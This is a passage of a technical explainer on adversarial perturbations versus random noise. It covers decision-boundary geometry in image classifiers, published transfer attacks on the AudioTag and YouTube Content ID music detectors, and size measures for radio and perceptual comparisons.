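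Individual images fit the prediction less closely than the overall trend does. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, the ImageNet network classified it as "miniature poodle" on 0.1% of draws. If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search aimed at that class found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong class found "indri" at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for poodle. How often noise produces one wrong class is a poor guide to the distance to another, so a tester should count errors of every kind.

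Noise training adds Gaussian noise to the training images, here with σ up to 0.4, while adversarial training uses images altered by an attack. Both methods raised the 1% noise level and the distance to the nearest error on average, but noise training raised the noise level more and adversarial training raised the distance more. The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the flat-boundary line, with errors further away than a flat boundary would predict from its noise results. Its noise-to-adversarial ratio was therefore lower than the flat value, even though the training had made it more robust on both measures.

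An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clearer exception. It resisted small adversarial perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better against random noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

Training with noise doesn't eliminate errors on noisy images either. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Robustness to one kind of random change also does not guarantee robustness to another. On ImageNet, noise training raised average accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered it in simulated fog from 60.0% to 54.0%.

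Ford and colleagues have a stronger argument for images that already contain noise. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s that applies to error regions of any shape. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ below 50%, at least half of the noisy images lie within zσ of an error. The median distance to an error is largest when the boundary is flat. At σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, that maximum is 0.23, and a network would need an error rate below about 3 in 10 million to raise it to 0.5. All five networks in the test were already close to the limit, so they couldn't have become much more robust around noisy images without making fewer errors in noise. The theorem doesn't give the distance from the clean image, which most adversarial tests measure.

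### When random failures become exponentially rare

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They argue that random noise is a hopelessly inefficient way to discover that a classifier is vulnerable. For a flat boundary at distance D and noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R, they prove that

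P(failure) ≤ ½ · (1 − D²/R²)^(d/2)

If R is ten times D, the bound is about 1% for 784 dimensions, 1 in 10 million for 3,072, and less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰ for 150,528.

The geometry is the same as in Ford and colleagues' example, but the results differ because the two papers fix different quantities as the dimension grows. Sutton and colleagues fix the total length R, so the noise per value shrinks as 1/√d. Ford and colleagues fix the noise per value, so the total length grows as √d. For a flat boundary, the failure rate depends on √d · D/R. It stays the same if this quantity is constant and falls sharply if it grows. Sutton and colleagues warn that fixing the ℓ∞ norm of the noise makes its ℓ2 norm grow with √d, which affects their result.

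They also describe a case in which noise still causes failures with R fixed. Their two classes fill the halves of a ball and touch along the flat cut. In high dimensions, most points in each half lie within about 1/√d of the cut. D then shrinks as fast as the perpendicular part of the noise, so the failure rate settles at a constant above zero. They conclude that random tests miss adversarial weakness because of the gap between a typical input and the boundary.

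Their experiments compare noise with the smallest adversarial perturbation they found for each image. An image counted as vulnerable to noise if any of 2,000 random perturbations defeated the classifier. The first three rows are medians over many two-class problems, and the last two are networks with 1,000 classes. The final column is the share that a flat boundary at the measured adversarial distance would give:

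| Test images | d | Noise up to 5 × attack | Noise up to 10 × attack | Flat boundary, 10 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 13.35% | 57.43% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 5.1% | 36.07% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.57% | 40.57% | 0.003% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | not tested | 2.5% | practically 0% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | not tested | 1.4% | practically 0% |

Noise clearly works less well than the attack, and least well in the highest dimension, but the results fit a flat boundary poorly. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, noise succeeded on far more images than it would with a flat boundary, most likely because the attack was weak. The attack measured the distance along a single direction for each image, so it gave only an upper bound on the minimum distance. On CIFAR-10, attack norms about 1.6 times larger than the minimum would be enough to explain the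 40.57% success rate of noise. On Fashion MNIST, noise succeeded on fewer images than expected. A weak attack can't explain that, so some of the boundaries there probably bend away from the input.

Each analysis suits a different kind of noise test. If the noise is large enough to cause errors at a measurable rate, that rate gives a reasonable estimate of the distance to the nearest error. If the noise is only a few times the size of a known attack, hardly any random draw will cause an error in a high dimension, so the absence of errors is no evidence that the attack doesn't exist.

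Testing with larger noise is more effective than testing with more draws. If 300 draws at σ = 0.1 produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For a flat boundary, this means that D is at least 0.23. A million draws without a failure would put the rate below 3 in a million and D above 0.45. This roughly doubles the lower bound on D but takes more than 3,000 times as many draws. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.2 would give a slightly higher bound with only 300 draws, if none failed.

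The two papers disagree about training with noise. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved adversarial robustness. Sutton and colleagues report that training with even large noise did not significantly reduce the share of CIFAR-10 images vulnerable to attack, and that it greatly reduced accuracy. The results may differ partly because the papers used different measures, since the nearest error can move somewhat further away while an attack still succeeds on nearly every image. The networks also differed, so the question remains open.

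### Checking the relation on newer models

All of these comparisons between attacks and noise used image classifiers designed in 2016 or earlier. They don't establish that the decision boundaries of a model from 2025 or 2026, or of an audio detector, are equally flat.

A tester can check a particular model without knowing its design. For each input, the tester finds the σ at which Gaussian noise causes errors on 1% of draws, then compares 2.33σ with the norm of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that a strong attack finds. The two should be similar if the boundary is nearly flat. If the attack's norm is much smaller, the nearest errors lie in a region too narrow for noise to hit often. If it is much larger, either the boundary curves around the input or the attack missed a closer error, so the tester should try a stronger attack before trusting the figure.

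## Worked example: two music copyright detectors

Saadatpanah and colleagues tested two commercial music detectors with adversarial perturbations and random noise. The detectors were AudioTag, the music recognition service whose claim to resist noise was mentioned at the start, and Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in uploaded videos. The study's main table has only twelve numbers, so a reader can check most of it by hand.

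### The test

Detectors of this kind reduce a recording to a fingerprint, a compact list of features, and look for a match in a database. *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (Wang, 2003) describes the version used by the music app Shazam. It finds the points in time and frequency that have more energy than the points around them, and combines pairs of these peaks into codes called hashes. Each stored song's score is the number of its hashes that match the recording's at consistent times. The detector recognises a song if its score reaches a threshold, which the developers set high enough to make false matches rare.

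Both services are proprietary, so Saadatpanah and colleagues used transfer attacks. They built a neural network that imitates Shazam's published method, used its gradients to find perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget that change a song's fingerprint, and submitted the altered songs to the services. A "remix" version of the attack also pushed the fingerprint towards that of another song, which made the altered song sound more natural.

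The June 2019 preprint used 30-second excerpts from two songs, Stevie Wonder's "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" and Kesha's "Tik Tok", and gave no success rates. The version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2020 used 30-second excerpts from the top Billboard songs of the previous ten years. It describes the sizes below as those required to fool AudioTag on 90% of the songs and YouTube on 67%:

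| Service and norm | Default attack | Remix attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioTag, ℓ∞ | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| AudioTag, ℓ2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| YouTube, ℓ∞ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| YouTube, ℓ2 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

All twelve numbers are the same in the preprint. Saadatpanah and colleagues probably chose the budgets on the first two songs, kept them for the larger set, and counted how many songs evaded detection. They mention repeating the YouTube experiments with identical settings. If they did reuse the budgets, 90% and 67% are results at two chosen budgets, which may not be the smallest that would achieve those rates.

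It's also unclear whether the noise met the same criteria. The ICML wording seems to cover the whole table, but the noise figures were already in the preprint, which reported no success rates. If those figures describe noise that worked on two songs, each ratio compares a result on two songs with a result on many.

### The ratios and their rounding

Saadatpanah and colleagues describe the noise as roughly 4 times larger than the default attack on AudioTag and 3 times larger on YouTube, both in the ℓ∞ norm. The table's figures have only one or two significant digits, so rounding matters. A reported 0.03 could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035, and a reported 0.12 anything from 0.115 to 0.125. The smallest possible ratio is then 0.115/0.035, or 3.3, and the largest is 0.125/0.025, or 5.0. The same calculation for each pair gives:

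| Service and norm | Noise ÷ default attack | Range from rounding | In decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioTag, ℓ∞ | 4.0 | 3.3 to 5.0 | 12.0 (10.3 to 14.0) |
| AudioTag, ℓ2 | 3.0 | 2.2 to 4.3 | 9.5 (6.8 to 12.7) |
| YouTube, ℓ∞ | 3.2 | 3.0 to 3.4 | 10.1 (9.5 to 10.7) |
| YouTube, ℓ2 | 2.7 | 2.5 to 3.0 | 8.7 (7.8 to 9.5) |

The decibel figures are 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, the usual conversion for amplitudes.

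The ℓ∞ ranges are probably too wide. The ICML version equates the ℓ∞ norm of the YouTube attacks with the budget ε, and people tend to choose round budgets. If the budgets were exactly 0.03 for AudioTag and 0.10 for YouTube, only the noise figures have rounding error, and the ranges narrow to 3.8–4.2 for AudioTag and 3.15–3.25 for YouTube. The ℓ2 ranges don't change, because nobody chose the ℓ2 figures in advance.

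### What the ℓ2 figures measure

The ℓ2 figures can't be ordinary ℓ2 norms, because each is smaller than the ℓ∞ figure for the same perturbation, and a vector's ℓ2 norm is never smaller than its ℓ∞ norm.

The obvious candidate is the RMS size, which cannot exceed the ℓ∞ norm. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget also tends to push many samples close to the limit, so its RMS size should be a large fraction of the budget. The fraction here is about 0.7 for the default attack on both services and 0.8 for the remix attack on YouTube. The noise has a fraction of 0.5 on AudioTag and 0.59 on YouTube, where uniform noise would give 0.58. These are all reasonable values for an RMS size.

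The raw norms would be far larger. A 30-second clip has 240,000 samples at 8,000 samples per second and about 1.3 million at 44,100. An RMS size of 0.07 is then a raw ℓ2 norm of about 34 or 80. (The paper doesn't give the sampling rate, so a reader can't tell which.)

This is still an inference, because dividing each perturbation's norm by the song's norm would also produce small numbers. The ratios are the same under either reading, as long as the attack and the noise had the same divisor.

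The value range is also ambiguous. Saadatpanah and colleagues normalised the signals to lie between 0 and 1, but audio software usually stores samples between −1 and 1. If they shifted and halved the samples to fit, every size in the table would double on the usual scale, and the ratios would again stay the same.

### Which noise fits the figures

The paper calls the baseline "random noise" without naming a distribution. Its project page, *Attacks on copyright systems* (University of Maryland), mentions "random Gaussian noise" for AudioTag and "random white noise" for Content ID. White noise has equal power at all frequencies, but its values can follow different distributions.

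If the ℓ2 figures are RMS sizes, the ratio of peak to RMS size narrows the choice. For the AudioTag noise, the ratio is 0.12/0.06 = 2.0, but could be anywhere from 1.77 to 2.27 because the figures are rounded. For the YouTube noise, it is 0.32/0.19 = 1.68, with a range of 1.62 to 1.76. In the table below, clipping applies to the noise itself, not the altered signal.

| Noise | Peak ÷ RMS | AudioTag | YouTube |
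|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.73 | just too low | fits |
| Gaussian clipped at 1.5σ | 1.70 | too low | fits |
| Gaussian clipped at 1.9σ | 2.00 | fits | too high |
| Gaussian, not clipped | about 5 | far too high | far too high |

The noise was clearly not unclipped Gaussian. With a peak of 0.32 over 30 seconds, unclipped Gaussian noise would have an RMS size of only about 0.07, the same as the default attack on YouTube. The reported ℓ∞ ratio of about 3 would then have come entirely from the noise's occasional extreme values, and a reader with only the ℓ∞ row couldn't have ruled this out.

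The two ranges don't overlap, so no single shape of noise fits both services exactly. The gap is less than 1%, though, and a small rounding error would close it. Uniform noise would fit both if the figures had been cut off after two decimals instead of rounded, but only if the YouTube peak was just under 0.33. Gaussian noise clipped near 1.6σ comes about as close to fitting both. The AudioTag noise may instead have been clipped Gaussian and the YouTube noise uniform, which would agree with the wording of the project page.

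### The white-box figures

The study also includes a white-box test on the imitation network itself. It measures how large a perturbation has to be to remove a given share of a song's hashes:

| Hashes removed | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.038 |
| ℓ2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

Removing hashes doesn't necessarily defeat a detector. Wang reports that a heavily corrupted 15-second sample can still produce a match when only 1–2% of its hashes survive. By that standard, removing 90% of the hashes would leave enough for a match, and removing 99% would be borderline. According to the University of Maryland page, the number needed depends on how the developers balance missed songs against false matches. The distance to the decision boundary could therefore be near the top of this range or beyond it.

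From 90% to 99%, the ℓ∞ norm more than triples but the ℓ2 figure rises by only half, so the extra perturbation must be concentrated in relatively few samples. If the ℓ2 figures are RMS sizes, at most about 2.5% of the samples can be at the peak of 0.038, because a larger share would raise the RMS size above 0.006. By the same calculation, up to about half the samples could be at the peak in the default attack on YouTube.

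Because of this difference in shape, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms rank the white-box attack and the transfer attack on AudioTag differently. The white-box perturbation that removes 99% of the hashes has a larger ℓ∞ norm (0.038) than the transfer perturbation that fooled AudioTag on 90% of songs (0.03), even though the white-box attack uses knowledge of the detector. The white-box perturbation's ℓ2 norm is less than a third as large (0.006 against 0.02). The two attacks also used different objectives.

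The white-box test has no noise baseline. YouTube's noise figure of 0.32 and the white-box figure of 0.012 come from different detectors, so their ratio of 27 can't substitute for one. A baseline would be easy to produce, because the imitation network can be tested without limit. A tester would add noise to the same songs until the network lost 90%, 95% and 99% of the hashes, and report the size of the noise in both norms.

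### Why the ratios are only 3 to 4

To cross a flat decision boundary, white noise has to be √d/z times as large as the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that crosses it. AudioTag's manual for programmers (2019) lists the service's native format as mono audio at 8,000 samples per second, so a 30-second clip has 240,000 values and √d is about 490. The predicted ratio is then about 210 at a failure rate of 1% and 380 at 10%, but the measured ℓ2 ratio is 3. The study doesn't establish the reason for this difference, and the explanations that follow are inferences.

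Part of the gap must come from using transfer attacks, which don't find the smallest perturbation that defeats the real detector. But for this to explain the whole gap, with a true ratio of 210 on AudioTag, the transfer attack's perturbation would have to be about 70 times the minimum size. For a rough idea of what is plausible, suppose the smallest perturbations for the real services were as small as the white-box ones for the imitation network, with ℓ2 figures between 0.004 and 0.006. The noise-to-adversarial ratio would then be between 10 and 15 on AudioTag and between 32 and 48 on YouTube. These ratios are several times the measured ones but still well below 210.

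A perturbation can lose much of its effect when it is transferred to another detector. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for AI-generated music, computed perturbations on two networks that take the raw waveform as input. The perturbations made these networks miss far more AI-generated music, but neural detectors that work from spectrograms (plots of frequency content over time) missed only around 9–12%. Copyright detection is a different task, but the result shows how much a transferred perturbation's effect can depend on the choice of substitute network.

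The other possible explanation is that the boundary isn't flat. If the 90% and 67% criteria apply to the noise as well, the noise exceeded the 50% limit for a flat boundary on both services. A later test also suggests the boundary isn't flat. Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Perception-Aware Attack*, got random noise past Content ID on 80% of 30-second clips. They used only clips that had already defeated their own substitute detector, which may have raised the rate somewhat, but 80% is well above 50%.

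A detector that counts matching hashes could easily behave like this. Noise lowers the score by hiding some of a song's peaks and creating false ones, and the same noise with its sign flipped does about as much damage. Suppose a clip produces 1,000 hashes and the detector needs 20 matches. If each hash has a 5% chance of surviving the noise, about 50 survive, give or take 7, and the detector almost never fails. If louder noise reduces the chance to 1%, about 10 survive, give or take 3, and the detector fails on more than 99% of draws. These figures treat the hashes as independent, but real hashes share peaks, so the scores would vary more. At a given loudness, different draws destroy different hashes but about the same number of them, so noise that is loud enough defeats the detector in almost any direction.

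Wang's measurements are consistent with this. He mixed song excerpts with noise recorded in a pub and searched for them in a database of 10,000 tracks. The recognition rate fell to 50% when the noise had about twice the power of the music for 5-second excerpts, four times for 10-second excerpts and eight times for 15-second excerpts. A longer excerpt has more hashes to lose before the score drops below the threshold. These figures are averages over many songs, so they don't show how abruptly recognition fails for any one of them.

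An attacker still has an advantage over noise with such a detector, but it has little to do with √d. White noise spreads its power over the whole recording, including the parts that contribute nothing to the fingerprint. If the relevant parts made up a ninth of the spectrogram, an attacker could disturb only those parts, as strongly as the noise does, with a ninth of the power. The attack's RMS size would then be a third of the noise's. This estimate is crude, because a real attack can also choose the form of the disturbance, but it gives a ratio of the right size without using the number of samples.

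AudioTag's low sampling rate makes the small ratio even more puzzling. Audio at 8,000 samples per second contains no frequencies above 4,000 Hz. If Saadatpanah and colleagues added white noise to clips at 44,100 samples per second, which is common for music, the service would have discarded about 82% of the noise's power, reducing its RMS size from 0.06 to about 0.026. If the adversarial perturbation lay entirely below 4,000 Hz, the ratio at the detector's input would be only about 1.3. The actual ratio depends on the clips' sampling rate and the perturbation's frequency content, which are unknown.

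### AudioTag against YouTube

YouTube is more robust than AudioTag against both kinds of perturbation, even though its ratio is lower. Fooling YouTube took 2.7 times as much noise as fooling AudioTag when measured by ℓ∞, and 3.2 times as much by ℓ2. The adversarial perturbations that fooled YouTube were 3.3 and 3.5 times as large, respectively, and were clearly audible. YouTube's ratio is lower only because its advantage over AudioTag is somewhat greater against the attack than against noise.

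The difference in success rates probably makes YouTube look weaker than it was. Its figures are for perturbations that fooled it on 67% of songs, and fooling it on 90%, as with AudioTag, would presumably have taken larger ones. It is hard to tell how much larger. In a 2022 study, Duan and colleagues ran the attack code of Saadatpanah and colleagues on YouTube, and success rose gradually from 20% to 80% as the distortion increased. But they measured distortion by a predicted listener rating, so their results can't be converted to norms.

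It's less certain that the two ratios really differ. The ℓ∞ ranges are well apart if the budgets were exactly 0.03 and 0.10, but YouTube's ℓ2 range of 2.5 to 3.0 lies inside AudioTag's range of 2.2 to 4.3.

Even a real difference might be due more to the substitute network than to the detectors. Saadatpanah and colleagues suspected that AudioTag's fingerprinting resembled their substitute, because such small perturbations fooled it. AudioTag's developer, Alex Radzishevsky, gives this some support in an interview with Bokor, in *AudioTag*. He describes his technology as classical signal processing without machine learning, and explains that most such algorithms look for prominent events in time and frequency. But he also stresses that he extracts features differently from Shazam. If AudioTag is closer to the substitute than Content ID is, the attack would lose less of its effectiveness when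 transferred to AudioTag. That alone would raise AudioTag's ratio, whatever the shape of either detector's boundary.

The test is inconclusive about AudioTag's claim to resist noise. The claim doesn't specify a noise level, and the paper doesn't report how loud the noise was relative to the music. Noise with an RMS size of 0.06 could be much quieter than a loud song or about as loud as a quiet one.

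All these sizes describe the services as they were in 2019 and 2020. Duan and colleagues found that Content ID could still be fooled in 2022, and that noise still caused the most distortion for a given success rate. They reported the problem to Google, which decided not to track it as a security bug. Fingerprinting research has since moved towards trained networks. For example, in *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025) start from networks already trained on large amounts of music and train them further on stretched, pitch-shifted, compressed and filtered recordings. Such a network may have a very different noise-to-adversarial ratio from a detector that counts matching peaks.

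## Comparing sizes across images, audio and radio signals

The standard ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 images is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the perturbations that fooled AudioTag had an ℓ∞ size of 0.03. The two figures are close by coincidence, since researchers chose the image budget in advance, while the music figure is the size of an attack that worked on 90% of songs. Even two measured sizes of 0.03 would be hard to compare, because a song and an image differ in number of values, resolution, scale and signal strength.

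### Length, resolution and signal strength

Doubling the length of a clip multiplies the raw ℓ2 norm of a steady hiss by √2, because there are twice as many squared changes to add up. At 8,000 samples per second, a hiss with an RMS size of 0.02 has a raw norm of 9.8 over thirty seconds and 13.9 over a minute, though it is equally loud in both clips. Changing every value in a 32 by 32 colour image by 8/255 gives a raw norm of only 1.74, even though the RMS size is larger (0.031).

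Using the RMS size removes this effect, but resolution can still distort a comparison with noise, because many image detectors shrink their input first. If the software averages each two-by-two block of pixels into one, independent noise with a standard deviation of σ falls to σ/2 because the four changes partly cancel, while a perturbation that changes all four pixels equally keeps its full size. A noise-to-adversarial ratio of 10 in the original image then becomes 5 in the image that the detector classifies.

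The RMS size of a perturbation also doesn't account for the strength of the signal it is added to, even when the signals being compared use the same value range. A hiss with an RMS size of 0.01 is faint behind a loud passage but obvious behind a quiet one.

### Decibel measures

Engineers deal with signal strength by comparing powers. The power of a signal is the mean of its squared values, which is the square of its RMS size. Three ratios are useful here, each expressed in decibels as ten times the base-10 logarithm:

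- The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal's power divided by that of the noise it already contains.
- The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the perturbation's power divided by the signal's.
- The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is the perturbation's power divided by that of the noise already in the signal.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) introduced the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) for radio. In decibels, PNR = PSR + SNR, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. A difference of 10 dB is a factor of 10 in power and about 3.2 in RMS size, and 20 dB is a factor of 10 in RMS size.

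The table converts one perturbation in two passages of the same recording:

| | Loud passage | Quiet passage |
|---|---|---|
| Signal (RMS) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Background noise (RMS) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Perturbation (RMS) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SNR | 20 dB | 0 dB |
| PSR | −26 dB | −6 dB |
| PNR | −6 dB | −6 dB |

If the two passages are equally long, the PSR for the whole recording is −23 dB, which does not reveal the PSR of −6 dB in the quiet half.

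The background noise in the table is separate from the noise that a tester adds to find a noise threshold. Suppose added noise defeats the detector at an RMS size of 0.08. In the loud passage, this noise has a PSR of −8 dB, which is 18 dB above that of the adversarial perturbation, so the noise-to-adversarial ratio is 8.

Much of a photograph's power comes from its average brightness, so the PSR depends on whether that average is subtracted first. If an image has an average pixel value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a change of 8/255 to every value has a PSR of −24 dB relative to the total power, but only −10 dB relative to the variation around the average, which is what makes up the picture. Audio on a scale from 0 to 1 has the same problem, since silence is then at 0.5. Anyone who reports a PSR should say whether they subtracted the average.

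### Radio signals

Power is the natural measure of a perturbation's size in radio, because an attacker has to transmit the perturbation to disturb a receiver. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) add in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* that a radio signal's absolute values generally matter less than its power relative to something else, such as noise.

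Sadeghi and Larsson attacked a network that identifies a signal's modulation, the scheme by which a transmitter encodes data in a radio wave. They used a public dataset of 220,000 synthetic signals with 11 kinds of modulation and SNRs from −20 to 18 dB. Each signal has 128 samples of two numbers, so d = 256. For each signal and each possible target class, they computed a gradient and searched along it for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer. They then kept the smallest one across all classes. This gives only an upper bound on the minimum, but the perturbations were already small. At all three SNRs shown, a perturbation with about the same power as the background noise could make the network misclassify every signal.

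They call a perturbation quasi-imperceptible to a receiver if its PNR is at most 0 dB. This threshold is reasonable for a clear signal, but for the weakest signals in the dataset, with an SNR of −20 dB, it would allow a perturbation with 100 times the signal's power.

Sadeghi and Larsson compared ordinary jamming with a universal perturbation, a single perturbation meant to work on every signal. They computed it from the direction that a sample of gradients had most in common, and simulated jamming with Gaussian noise of the same power. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −10 dB, the universal perturbation halved the network's accuracy, while jamming did considerably less damage. A universal perturbation computed on a substitute network and shifted randomly in time worked nearly as well as the white-box one. The test compares accuracy at equal power, so it doesn't give a noise-to-adversarial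 ratio, which would require the two powers that reduce accuracy to the same level.

Flowers and colleagues measured this on the same dataset with a similar network. Their attack changes every value by the same amount, ε, up or down depending on the gradient's sign. At a PSR of −10 dB, it reduced accuracy to below that of random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, or 2.5 times the RMS size, to do the same. In the ℓ∞ norm, the ratio could be as high as 8, because Gaussian noise over 256 values peaks at up to about 3.3 times its RMS size. The attack took a single step, so a stronger one would probably raise both ratios.

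The attack's ε was about 0.079. Flowers and colleagues compare this with the 0.007 that Goodfellow and colleagues used to make an image classifier misidentify a panda, but they warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks are very different and the image had at least 196,608 values. Signal strength also affects the comparison. Flowers and colleagues scale the radio signals to an RMS size of 0.25 per value, so a change of 0.079 is nearly a third of the signal.

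One experiment tested the effect of input length by training three copies of a network on inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples. With very weak perturbations, the network with the longest input was the most accurate. Above a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −15 dB, the order was completely reversed. At equal PSR, an attack on 512 samples has twice the ℓ2 norm of an attack on 128, so expressing sizes in decibels doesn't remove the advantage that a longer input gives the attacker.

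Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, returned to the dataset and network design of Sadeghi and Larsson. They convert a PNR into an ℓ2 norm with the formula

‖δ‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ · √(PNR / (SNR + 1))

Both ratios here are plain numbers, not decibels. The 1 appears because the recording x contains noise as well as signal, so its power is (SNR + 1) times the noise power. At an SNR of 10 dB, the perturbation's norm is 0.30 times the recording's norm when the PNR is 0 dB, and 0.095 times when the PNR is −10 dB.

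The table gives the accuracy under attack for five of the modulations at that SNR:

| Modulation | No defence, PNR −10 dB | No defence, PNR 0 dB | Defence, PNR −10 dB | Defence, PNR 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 2% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| QAM64 | 13% | 0% | 59% | 34% |
| BPSK | 64% | 0% | 66% | 7% |
| AM-DSB | 61% | 21% | 86% | 61% |
| PAM4 | 86% | 37% | 83% | 46% |

Perturbations of equal relative power have very different effects, even on the same classifier. A perturbation as strong as the noise leaves more than a third of PAM4 signals correctly classified, so the 100% failure rate in the earlier study doesn't hold for every modulation here.

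The defence trains the network with Gaussian noise and softened labels, then uses a second classifier to reject doubtful inputs. Zhang and colleagues counted the rejection of an attacked signal as correct, which favours the defence in this table. They set the threshold to reject 10% of the unaltered signals that the system would otherwise classify correctly. They also found the defence robust to Gaussian jamming.

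In radio, a perturbation's size can be judged by its effect on the intended receiver. A sender may add a perturbation to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper, but the receiver still has to decode the message. Flowers and colleagues therefore measured the bit error rate, the share of transmitted bits that the receiver gets wrong. With a perturbation 8 dB below a BPSK signal, the sender needed about 2 dB more power to keep the bit error rate at its usual level. Hiding a QPSK signal required about 4 dB of extra power.

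### Why equal norms look or sound different

For a photograph or a song, the closest equivalent is whether a person notices the change. A norm is poorly suited to predicting this because it depends only on the sizes of the individual changes. Rearranging the values of a perturbation leaves every ℓp norm the same but can turn smooth shading into speckle. The norm also doesn't depend on the original image or sound, although speckle is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass. Borji (2022) objects in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that norms weight all pixels equally, even though some, such as those along edges, matter more to human vision.

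For music, Duan and colleagues give the example of adding a song to itself, which only raises the volume. This perturbation has a PSR of 0 dB, as does white noise with the same power as the music.

Whether a listener hears an added sound also depends on auditory masking. The inner ear separates sound into frequency bands, and a loud sound can make weaker sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. This effect extends further to higher frequencies than to lower ones, and continues for a fraction of a second after the loud sound ends. Software can estimate a masking threshold, the level below which an added sound should be inaudible, for each band and each short stretch of a recording. Suppose the threshold is an RMS size of 0.005 in a band full of music and 0.0001 in a nearly empty one. A perturbation with an RMS size of 0.002 in each band should be inaudible in the first but is 26 dB above the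 threshold in the second.

Duan and colleagues adjusted the attack of Saadatpanah and colleagues to the masking threshold and tried it on YouTube's Content ID. They predicted how listeners would rate the results, from 0 for an imperceptible change to 5 for a very noisy one. As the success rate rose from 20% to 80%, the predicted rating rose from 2.30 to 3.60, compared with 2.70 to nearly 4 for the original attack. Masking helped, but the changes were still noticeable. A plausible reason is that fingerprints rely on the strongest peaks in the music, and a sound weak enough to be masked by a peak does little to change it.

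### What people notice

The predicted ratings come from a listening study, in which 35 students compared 60 pairs of original and altered five-second clips. Some clips had added noise and others had extra notes. Duan and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the ratings and several measures of size. A correlation of 1 means that the two always rise together, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

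| Measure | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm | SNR | Fitted measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with ratings | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Norms and SNR both performed poorly, but the mix of noise and notes made the task harder. SNR would probably do much better at ranking several levels of one kind of noise.

The fitted measure combines changes in pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness. Its correlation overstates how well it works, because Duan and colleagues fitted it to ratings from this study. Loudness, the feature most closely related to a norm, contributed the most, and leaving it out raised the mean squared error from 0.15 to 0.35. In a later test on attacked music, the error was 0.41 for listeners from the original group and 0.58 for new ones. A version fitted without noisy clips had errors of 2.0 and 2.3, so a measure of this kind can fail badly on changes its training examples didn't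 include.

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) showed participants an original image and an altered version for one second each, separated by a quarter-second blank, and asked whether the two were the same or different. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack at three sizes each. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which gives an idea of the error rate. Kinds of attack that were about equally visible had very different ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes.

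A measure called LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, matched the answers much better. The software passes both images through an image classifier and records the outputs of its internal layers. It scales the outputs at each position to the same norm, adjusts for the size of each layer, and joins everything into one long list, φ(x). The LPIPS distance is then

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

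This is still an ℓ2 distance, but between the network's features instead of the pixels. The original version also weights the features to fit human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues left out this weighting. With AlexNet as the network, the average distance for each kind and size of attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of participants who noticed a difference. The correlation may be weaker for individual images.

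### Fooling a learned measure

Since LPIPS relies on a neural network, an adversary can attack it too. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 sets of images, each with a reference and two distorted versions, for which all the human judges had agreed on which version was closer to the reference. They perturbed the version that the measure rated closer to try to reverse the ranking. The ℓ∞ limit was 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

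The table includes DISTS, another learned measure. The last column is the share of all sets on which the measure agreed with the judges and the attack failed to change its answer:

| Measure | Agreed with judges | Correct answers reversed | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 80% | 24% | 61% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 20% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 72% |

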